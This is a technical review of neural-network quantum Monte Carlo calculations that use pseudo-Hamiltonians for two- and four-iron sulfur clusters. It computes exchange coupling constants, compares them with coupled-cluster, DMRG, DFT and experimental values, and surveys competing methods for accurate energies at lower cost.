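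where the energies are relative to the $S=0$ level. The exchange coupling constant $J$ (unrelated to the Jastrow factor) sets the spacing of the levels. If $J$ is positive, opposite spins have the lower energy and the pair is antiferromagnetic. Some papers put a minus sign in front of $2J$, which reverses the sign of every value. The values below all follow the formula above.

In the **high-spin state**, all ten unpaired electrons have parallel spins, so the total spin is 5 and the average of the squared spin, $\langle S^2\rangle$, is $5\times6=30$. A single arrangement of the electrons describes this state well.

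In the **broken-symmetry state**, the five unpaired electrons on one iron atom have spin up and the five on the other have spin down. The state gets its name because this makes two otherwise equivalent atoms different. In the true ground state, which has $S=0$, the atoms are equivalent, but describing that state takes many electron arrangements. The broken-symmetry state is a mixture of several spin levels and has an ideal $\langle S^2\rangle$ of 5. Chemists use it because a single determinant can represent it, although it isn't an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation.

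Schurkus, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Prediction of Magnetic Exchange Coupling Constants from Broken-Symmetry Coupled Cluster Calculations*, show how to get $J$ from these two states. The square of the total spin is

$$\hat{\mathbf S}^2=\hat{\mathbf S}_1^2+\hat{\mathbf S}_2^2+2\,\hat{\mathbf S}_1\cdot\hat{\mathbf S}_2 .$$

In the Heisenberg model, the energy of any state, including a mixture, is therefore $J\langle S^2\rangle$ plus a constant. Subtracting one state from the other removes the constant:

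$$J=\frac{E_{\rm HS}-E_{\rm BS}}{\langle S^2\rangle_{\rm HS}-\langle S^2\rangle_{\rm BS}} .$$

This is Yamaguchi's formula. An older one, from Noodleman, assumes the ideal spin values and always divides by 25.

### Working out J

Fu and colleagues trained one network for each state, for 200,000 steps, and obtained these values:

| State | VMC energy (Ha) | $\langle S^2\rangle$ |
|---|---|---|
| Broken-symmetry | −467.8407(3) | 4.12 |
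| High-spin | −467.8147(3) | 30.03 |

The digit in brackets is the sampling error in the last decimal place, 0.3 mHa for each energy. Putting the numbers into the formula gives

$$J=\frac{0.0260}{30.03-4.12}=0.001003\ \text{Ha}.$$

Spectroscopists measure small energies in cm⁻¹. One hartree is 219,475 cm⁻¹, so $J$ is about 220 cm⁻¹. The published value is 221 cm⁻¹, and rounding in the published energies can account for the difference. The two sampling errors combine to $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx0.42$ mHa. Dividing by 25.91 and converting to cm⁻¹ gives an error of about 4 cm⁻¹ in $J$. Noodleman's formula would give 228 cm⁻¹ for $J$.

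Since $J$ is almost exactly 1 mHa, the model's levels are 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30 mHa for $S=0$ to 5. The two lowest are only 2 mHa apart, barely more than chemical accuracy. The calculation doesn't find the ground-state energy directly, but uses a broken-symmetry state about 4 mHa above it. The 26 mHa difference between this state and the $S=5$ state gives a more robust result, because an error of 1.6 mHa in that difference changes $J$ by only 14 cm⁻¹.

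### Comparison with other values

Fu and colleagues conclude that their $J$ agrees well with experiment and with high-level theory. The agreement with theory is much closer:

| Source of $J$ for the two-iron cluster | $J$ (cm⁻¹) |
|---|---|
| Experiment, on a similar molecule | 148 ± 16 |
| Hartree-Fock, broken-symmetry (Schurkus and colleagues) | 54 |
| CCSD, broken-symmetry (Schurkus and colleagues) | 154 |
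| CCSD(T), broken-symmetry (Schurkus and colleagues) | 191 |
| NNQMC with PH (Fu and colleagues) | 221 |
| DMRG (Sharma and colleagues) | 236 |
| DFT, earlier estimate cited by Sharma and colleagues | 310 |
| DFT with the PBE functional (Schurkus and colleagues) | 850 |

CCSD is coupled cluster without the correction for triple excitations, in which three electrons are excited at once. The neural-network result lies between those of CCSD(T) and DMRG, but it is about 50% above the measured value. DFT is much less accurate, and its results depend heavily on the choice of approximation.

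The experimental value comes from a 1976 study by Gillum and colleagues, who fitted the Heisenberg model to magnetic measurements of a molecule with the same Fe₂S₂ core but different outer groups. Fu and colleagues instead cite a 1993 paper by Haselhorst and colleagues. Schurkus and colleagues use that paper for another molecule, Fe₂OCl₆²⁻, in which oxygen bridges the iron atoms and $J$ is 112 cm⁻¹. The citation looks like a mistake, and 148 cm⁻¹ is the appropriate value for comparison.

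CCSD comes closest to experiment, but this is probably a coincidence. In the coupled-cluster series, $J$ rises from 54 to 154 to 191 cm⁻¹ as the treatment of correlation improves. Schurkus and colleagues expect the exact value to be slightly higher, which would put it near the neural and DMRG results. Some of the gap to experiment would then come from the different outer groups, the surroundings of the real molecule or the fit to the Heisenberg model.

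The theoretical values aren't fully comparable either, because Sharma and colleagues fitted $J$ to all six levels, while the broken-symmetry methods use two states. For Fe₂OCl₆²⁻, Schurkus and colleagues found that $J$ changed by 71 cm⁻¹ depending on which pair of levels they used. When Sharma and colleagues added a second term to the model to improve the fit, their best value of $J$ fell from 236 to 98 cm⁻¹. The 15 cm⁻¹ difference between the neural and DMRG values is therefore weak evidence of which method is more accurate.

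The coupled-cluster results are limited by a small basis set, and the DMRG results include only 30 electrons in 32 orbitals. The network treats 106 electrons and needs no basis set, but its results contain training errors and any errors from the PHs for iron and sulfur. No one has published ECP or all-electron energies for this cluster, so the two kinds of error can't be separated.

### The 268-electron cluster

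The larger molecule, Fe₄S₄(SCH₃)₄, has iron and sulfur atoms at alternate corners of a distorted cube, and an SCH₃ group on each iron atom. It has no net charge, so its electron count is the sum over its atoms:

| Element | Atoms | All electrons | Electrons in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 4 | 4 × 26 = 104 | 4 × 16 = 64 |
| Sulfur | 8 | 8 × 16 = 128 | 8 × 6 = 48 |
| Carbon | 4 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 |
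| Hydrogen | 12 | 12 × 1 = 12 | 12 |
| Total | 28 | 268 | 148 |

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Neural Networks and Pseudopotentials Expand Accurate Simulations of Complex Systems* reports that researchers modelled clusters "containing 268 electrons". The molecule has that many, but the network handles only 148 of them. This is not a record for neural wavefunctions, since Scherbela and colleagues had reported calculations with 180 electrons a month before the preprint appeared. The advance is in treating four strongly interacting iron atoms with such a network.

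All four iron atoms are Fe(III), so the molecule has 20 unpaired electrons. Fu and colleagues calculated only the high-spin state, in which all 20 spins are parallel and the total spin is 10. They trained the network for 500,000 steps and then ran DMC.

They also calculated how the spins on different iron atoms line up. For two parallel spins of $5/2$, the Heisenberg model gives a spin correlation $\langle \mathbf S_i\cdot\mathbf S_j\rangle$ of $2.5\times2.5=6.25$. The calculated values were between 3.1 and 3.8. The squared spin on each iron atom was about 6.5, compared with 8.75 for a spin of $5/2$, and the spin component along the chosen axis was about 1.9 instead of 2.5.

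Fu and colleagues attribute these differences to the transfer of spin and charge from iron to sulfur, which the Heisenberg model leaves out. The calculated correlations fit this explanation. Parallel spins of 1.9 along the axis on each iron atom would give a correlation of about $1.9\times1.9=3.6$, which is within the calculated range. The iron spins therefore still line up but are smaller than in the model. Together they account for 7.6 of the total spin of 10, with about a quarter elsewhere in the molecule. Sharma and colleagues had found the same effect in the two-iron cluster, where the squared spin on each iron atom was 5.5 to 5.7.

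The exact figures depend on which orbitals count as belonging to iron, and Fu and colleagues counted the 3d, 4s and 4d orbitals. The correlations are positive because they chose the high-spin state, which makes the spins parallel from the start, so the sign doesn't show which magnetic arrangement the molecule prefers. This state has a total spin of 10, so they ran the network with 84 spin-up and 64 spin-down electrons.

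### How far the energies were from exact

For the high-spin state of the four-iron cluster, VMC gave −734.8450(2) Ha and DMC gave −734.8918(7) Ha, a gap of 47 mHa, or about 30 times chemical accuracy. Fu and colleagues present the lower energy as a strength of combining DMC with the PH, and they expect the network's nodes to be accurate. Judging by this gap, the VMC energy was not close to the right answer, even though the training curve was smooth and stable. More training might have closed the gap, or the network might have been too small.

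DMC still has an error from the fixed-node approximation, and nobody has measured it for this molecule. The total energy can't be checked against other methods, because they use different Hamiltonians. The calculation therefore shows that training a network on such a molecule is feasible and gives a sensible spin distribution, but it does not test an energy difference.

The gap also matters for $J$, which comes from VMC alone. If the error grows in proportion to the number of electrons, the two-iron cluster's VMC energies would be about 34 mHa too high, which is more than the 26 mHa difference between the two states. This is only a rough guess, and those networks had less than half as many training steps. $J$ can still be accurate if the errors for the two states are nearly equal. For $J$ to be right to within 10%, the errors must differ by no more than 2.6 mHa.

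The errors in the two states may well not cancel completely. Antisymmetry already keeps the ten unpaired electrons apart in the high-spin state, but the network has to learn more of the correlation in the broken-symmetry state, so its error there is probably larger. That would make the calculated energy difference, and therefore $J$, too small. The coupled-cluster series supports this, since missing correlation lowered $J$ there too. A better-trained network might then give a value above 221 cm⁻¹, further from experiment. Running DMC on both states of the two-iron cluster would test this directly, but the published results include no DMC energies for either.

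### The low-spin states

Training on the broken-symmetry state often got stuck in local minima, solutions that no small change improves but that are not the best available. Fu and colleagues solved this by pretraining the network towards a Hartree-Fock solution that already had opposite spins on the two iron atoms. Training was then smoother and reached a lower energy than with ordinary Hartree-Fock pretraining. This is a reasonable use of chemical knowledge, but the network did not find the spin arrangement unaided. For a cluster whose arrangement is unknown, a user would have to try several starting points and compare the energies.

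With four iron atoms, there are more possible starting points. In a perfect cube there are three equivalent ways to divide the atoms into two pairs, with parallel spins within each pair and opposite spins between the pairs. When the cube is distorted, one of these has a lower energy than the others. Sharma and colleagues confirmed this pattern for a four-iron cluster with a charge of −2, whose ground state has a total spin of zero. The lowest state with a total spin of 1 was only 351 cm⁻¹ (1.6 mHa) higher. Even DMRG had an estimated error of 0.8 to 1.6 mHa for this gap. The VMC error of at least 47 mHa in the easier high-spin state is about 30 times the gap.

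Fu and colleagues did not calculate any low-spin state of their four-iron cluster. Their calculations also left out mobile electrons, because all the iron atoms in their molecules are Fe(III). Clusters that carry electrons in cells gain and lose them, and an added electron can move between iron atoms. When Sharma and colleagues added one electron to the two-iron cluster, they found ten closely spaced energy levels for each total spin, whereas the standard model has two.

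## Other ways to get accurate energies at lower cost

The PH speeds up a neural calculation by giving the network fewer electrons. Other groups have changed how the electrons interact inside the network, or used one training run for many molecules. Most of these ideas should also work with a PH, and Fu and colleagues propose several combinations. The neural calculations below, however, either include every electron or use ordinary ECPs.

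### Ignoring distant electrons

In the finite-range embeddings (FiRE) of Scherbela and colleagues, the features the network computes for each electron depend only on other electrons within a cutoff distance, usually 3 or 5 bohr. A separate Jastrow factor covers correlation over longer distances.

As a molecule grows, the number of electrons within the cutoff stays about the same, so most derivatives are zero and moving one electron affects only a few others. For carbon chains with up to 500 valence electrons, the time per training step grew as the number of electrons to the power 2.3, compared with 3.0 for earlier networks. With 200 valence electrons, a step was 12 to 16 times as fast. This speedup is in addition to the one from the Forward Laplacian.

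The energy differences were accurate too:

| Test | Reference | FiRE error (mHa) | CCSD(T) error (mHa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlet-triplet gaps of five hydrocarbons | Experiment | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Ionization energy of chloroferrocene | Experiment | 1.5 | 13 (small basis set) |
| Where a proton attaches to a two-iron complex | Combined coupled-cluster and DMRG estimate | 1.3 | 2.4 |

The two-iron complex is a model for nitrogenase, the enzyme that converts nitrogen to ammonia, and has 180 electrons in the calculation. The test measures an energy difference in a strongly correlated iron-sulfur molecule, whereas the pseudo-Hamiltonian work on the four-iron cluster did not calculate one.

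With a short cutoff, FiRE can underestimate long-range attraction. For two benzene molecules, it gave a binding energy of 2.9 mHa with a cutoff of 3 bohr and 4.6 mHa with 7 bohr, while the better of two experiments gave 4.4 mHa. Large molecules also need more training steps. Scherbela and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to reach a given error in the total energy grows as about the power 2.3 of the number of electrons. Each step also takes longer, so the total computation grows as about the power 4.6, and doubling the number of electrons takes about 24 times as much computation.

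A PH would reduce the number of electrons in both factors and preserve FiRE's zero derivatives, as it does LapNet's. But replacing the ECPs in FiRE calculations with PHs would save less time than it does in LapNet, because the shortcut that speeds up moving one electron also speeds up the ECPs' integrals over spheres. Fu and colleagues suggest combining FiRE with a PH for problems such as the P-cluster, an eight-iron cluster in nitrogenase.

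### Training one network for many systems

Studying a solid takes many similar calculations, because the researcher has to vary the size of the repeating block used to model the crystal, the distance between atoms and the boundary conditions. Gerard, Scherbela and colleagues (2024) trained one network on all these variations at once in *Transferable Neural Wavefunctions for Solids*. For chains of hydrogen atoms, they covered ten chain lengths with three boundary conditions each in 50,000 training steps, while an earlier network, DeepSolid, had needed 100,000 steps for every length. Extending the trained network to longer chains took 2,000 more steps.

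The same approach worked for lithium hydride. A network trained on a block with 32 electrons gave a good starting point for one with 108, and reduced the computation to about a fiftieth of DeepSolid's. For the smaller block, the calculated energy needed to separate the crystal into atoms was 177.3 mHa per LiH unit, compared with 175.3 mHa from experiment and 166.8 mHa from DeepSolid.

Sharing a network can introduce errors. Hydrogen chains change from metal to insulator as the atoms move apart. Gerard and colleagues found this transition at a spacing of 1.35 bohr, while earlier high-accuracy calculations had put it at 1.70. They suggest that their network may describe metals less well than insulators, which would shift the transition to a shorter spacing, although the earlier methods may also have been biased.

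In *NucleoNet*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one small network to cover the whole energy curve of a nitrogen molecule being pulled apart. When trained on 32 bond lengths, the network had an average error of 1.07 mHa. When trained on only six, it had an average error of 1.13 mHa over the same 32 points, most of which were not in the training set. Joint training also makes the curve smoother, because separate runs have unrelated errors. This approach would suit energy curves like the one for S₂.

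A more ambitious version trains on many different molecules. The overview *Position* (2026) describes Orbformer as the most ambitious attempt so far. Orbformer was trained on about 22,000 structures, including molecules with breaking bonds, but only with light elements, up to fluorine. *SATE* (Sereda, Chou and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to heavier elements, including transition metals, and built in the correct total spin. Its network was pretrained on 32 processors and then trained for another 20,000 steps on each new system. The resulting energy differences were 2.1 to 8.7 mHa from the reference values, outside chemical accuracy.

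Pretraining lowered the total energy in 20 of 21 cases compared with a random start, but in only 13 of 20 compared with a Hartree-Fock start. It did not always improve energy differences. For example, the error in scandium's ionization energy was 8.3 mHa with pretraining and 1.6 mHa with the Hartree-Fock start. Energy differences can get worse when the network improves more for an atom than for its ion, because their errors then no longer cancel.

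Controlling the total spin would be useful for iron-sulfur clusters, but the method needs much more computation there because it adds up determinants for different assignments of up and down spins. Sereda and colleagues applied it to systems with at most seven unpaired electrons, which need up to 35 assignments. By their formula, the complete set for a spin-zero state has 252 assignments for the two-iron cluster, which has ten unpaired electrons, and 184,756 for the four-iron cluster, which has 20.

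### Getting a better energy from the same network

*Enhancing Neural-Network Variational Monte Carlo through Basis Transformation* leaves the network alone and changes the function it has to represent. The physical wavefunction becomes a blurred copy of the network's output:

$$\tilde\psi(\mathbf r)=\int \psi(\mathbf x)\,G_\alpha(\mathbf x,\mathbf r)\,d\mathbf x .$$

Here $G_\alpha$ is a Gaussian, and the single parameter $\alpha$ sets its width. A very large $\alpha$ means no blurring. Training the network and $\alpha$ together is unstable, because a poorly trained network pushes $\alpha$ towards strong blurring, which makes the gradients noisier and the network worse. The researchers therefore train the network first, then hold it fixed while adjusting $\alpha$.

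The tests used the uniform electron gas, a standard model of electrons without individual nuclei, with FermiNet for 14 electrons and another type of network for 36. Blurring lowered the energy in every case. At several densities, it helped FermiNet more than going from one determinant to four, which adds over 10,000 parameters. Blurring mainly improves accuracy for little extra computation, and does not make each training step faster.

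Like the PH, this method makes the target easier for a network to learn. The two might work well together, since a blurred function cannot have a kink at a nucleus, and a PH removes that kink for the atoms it covers. But nobody knows how well the method works in molecules, where electrons concentrate around nuclei.

Extrapolation is simpler and works with any Hamiltonian. Suppose the trial wavefunction contains small weights $w_k$ of excited states that lie $\Delta_k$ above the ground state. The energy error and the variance of the local energy are then

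$$E-E_0=\sum_k w_k\Delta_k,\qquad \sigma^2\approx\sum_k w_k\Delta_k^2 .$$

If the important $\Delta_k$ are similar, the energy error and the variance fall in proportion during training, so a straight line through a plot of energy against variance gives an estimate of the energy at zero variance. For example, if the energy is −10.020 Ha at a variance of 0.4 and −10.030 Ha at 0.2, the line reaches −10.040 Ha at zero. This estimate is no longer an upper bound. Extrapolation reduced FiRE's average error for 11 weakly bound pairs of molecules from 2.3 to 0.5 mHa.

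*Toward Predictive Hydride Bond Energetics with Neural-Network Wavefunctions* (Shaikh, Mitas and colleagues, 2026) tested extrapolation to zero variance and to infinite training on four small hydrides, using Psiformer and ECPs. The extrapolation worked well for the hydrides of lithium, oxygen and titanium. For nickel hydride, the network still missed about 2% of the correlation energy. Increasing the number of determinants from 16 to 160 lowered its energy by 14 mHa, so longer training alone was not enough.

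That result also matters for the PH, because a nickel atom has 18 electrons with either the PH or the ECP used in this test, and LapNet also uses 16 determinants by default. A PH would make the calculation faster, but the network would still have to learn much the same wavefunction.

### Why other groups still use ECPs

By late 2026, researchers knew about the PH method but had not widely adopted it. Gao and colleagues cite the PH paper but test only molecules of light atoms, which would gain little from a PH. Sereda and colleagues write that PHs can reduce the computation further than ECPs and make calculations on iron-sulfur clusters possible, but they use ECPs for the metals in their own work.

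They do not explain this choice, but a likely reason is that their test set includes scandium, for which Ichibha and colleagues could not construct a reliable PH. Shaikh's study also uses ECPs, even though co-author Jaron Krogel had worked on hybrid PHs in 2020. Using ECPs let the team run coupled cluster and the neural network on exactly the same Hamiltonian, so the two methods' total energies were directly comparable.

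ECPs also keep improving. The September 2026 paper in the series *A new generation of effective core potentials* adds seven elements to its ccECPs, including mercury and radon, along with terms for spin-orbit coupling. It sometimes uses the same Bayesian search algorithm as the sulfur PH fit. The paper calls ccECPs the standard way to include heavy elements in neural wavefunctions. This claim comes from the developers of the potentials, but the 2026 neural studies of metals described here support it.

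The pseudo-Hamiltonian (PH) code in JaQMC is public, so software should be a smaller obstacle, but another group would still need a suitable PH for every heavy element in its molecule.

### Treating only the orbitals that matter most

DMRG and some neural methods reduce a molecule to an active space. The researcher selects the orbitals in which electrons can be arranged in several ways with nearly equal energy, usually those on the metal atoms and their neighbours. The method then finds the best wavefunction for the electrons in these orbitals and keeps the other electrons in fixed orbitals.

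The remaining problem can still be huge. A standard model of a four-iron cluster has 54 electrons in 36 orbitals, which allows

$$\binom{36}{27}^2\approx 9\times10^{15}$$

arrangements with 27 electrons of each spin. A model of FeMoco, the iron-molybdenum cluster where nitrogenase does its chemistry, has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals and more than $10^{35}$ arrangements.

PNNL's *AI Accelerators Deliver Accurate Models for Challenging Quantum Chemistry Calculations* (2026) reports DMRG calculations of FeMoco and cytochrome P450, a liver enzyme, run on Nvidia's Blackwell processors. These chips are fastest with low-precision numbers, which suit AI but not quantum chemistry. An energy near −327 Ha, as in the four-iron model, must be correct to about one part in 200,000 for chemical accuracy, but a 16-bit number typically has only three or four significant digits.

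The team therefore emulated double precision, which carries about 16 digits. Emulation generally splits each number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results. For example, 1234 × 5678 becomes four products of two-digit numbers. According to PNNL, this was the first quantum-chemistry calculation with emulated double precision to reach chemical accuracy. The news release gives no running times to compare with those of the PH.

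Here, chemical accuracy means only agreement with the correct energy for the active-space model. That energy can still differ from the real molecule's because the model leaves out much of the correlation with electrons and orbitals outside the active space.

Neural networks can also solve these models. *Spin-adapted neural-network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an energy for the FeMoco model competitive with recent DMRG results, using far fewer parameters. *Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* reports that its network, QiankunNet, matched DMRG for the low-spin ground state of a four-iron cluster and reproduced the state's spin pattern. The PH work doesn't include this kind of state.

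The QiankunNet paper compares its results directly with those from the PH preprint. For the magnetic coupling $J$ of the two-iron cluster, QiankunNet gives 189 cm⁻¹, closer to the experimental 148 cm⁻¹ than the PH value of 221 or the earlier DMRG value of 236. The paper presents this as evidence of accuracy, but the agreement may be partly accidental.

QiankunNet used 30 electrons in 20 orbitals, while the earlier DMRG study used 30 electrons in 32 orbitals. For the 20-orbital model, QiankunNet's ground-state energy was within 0.5 mHa of DMRG's, so the two methods would probably give similar values of $J$ for the same orbitals. QiankunNet's lower $J$ may therefore come from using fewer orbitals, since missing correlation also lowered $J$ in the coupled-cluster results.

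Active-space methods compete with PH-based NNQMC on strongly correlated molecules. They would gain little speed from a PH, because they work with fixed orbitals and don't have to evaluate a neural network at points on spheres to apply an ECP. PH-based NNQMC includes all the valence electrons, so it could help estimate what the active space misses.

### Accurate energies as training data

Slow, accurate methods can also provide training data for fast ones. In density functional theory, a neural network can learn the unknown term, the exchange-correlation energy, from accurate reference energies. The learned functional can then be used on new molecules without repeating the slow calculations. The functional from Microsoft Research and the University of New England was trained this way. A good learned functional is a strong competitor to NNQMC for everyday chemistry because it is much faster,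 but for strongly correlated molecules it needs reference data that standard methods may not be able to supply.

A machine-learned potential is faster still. It predicts energies and forces directly from the positions of the atoms, without modeling the electrons, so researchers can follow the atoms as they move. This matters for catalysts at high temperature. UChicago PME's *New method improves the accuracy of machine-learned potentials for simulating catalysts* describes an example from Laura Gagliardi's group that used MC-PDFT as the reference method. MC-PDFT combines several electron arrangements with density functional theory.

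The main difficulty was that a method of this kind can converge to different wavefunctions for two almost identical shapes of a molecule, which makes the energy jump. The group's algorithm, WASP, builds the starting wavefunction for a new shape from those of similar shapes, giving the most similar ones the most weight. With WASP, simulations that had taken months took minutes. So far, the group has shown this only for reactions driven by heat.

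NNQMC with a PH could supply the reference energies in such a scheme, particularly where faster methods disagree. The same consistency problem would arise, though joint training over many shapes would help. Producing enough data would also take a long time. If each run takes a day, roughly what the PH timings suggest for S₄ on eight V100s, 10,000 reference energies would take 27 years on one such machine. In the near future, NNQMC is better suited to checking or correcting a smaller number of important points. Potentials are also trained on forces, but the published PH tests cover only energies and spins.

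### Catalysts, materials and medicines

The press expected the PH method to help with all three. The iron-sulfur work is the relevant evidence for catalysts, but its four-iron calculation covers only one shape and one spin state. Designing a catalyst requires the energies of several steps and the barriers between them, but the PH tests include no reaction barriers. FiRE's proton test and the Chicago simulations are closer to that use.

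No one has yet reported a neural-network calculation that uses a PH for a solid. Fu and colleagues expect PHs to be straightforward to add to DeepSolid. Gerard and colleagues have shown that one network can be used for many versions of a crystal, but their solids contained only hydrogen, lithium and carbon. A PH would help much more with a solid such as a metal sulfide, which is also likely to be harder for the network.

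The case for medicines is weaker, because most drug molecules consist mainly of light atoms. How strongly a drug binds to a protein also depends on weak attractions, often only a few millihartrees per pair of neighbouring groups. LapNet and FiRE have been compared on such attractions between small molecules, but the PH has not.
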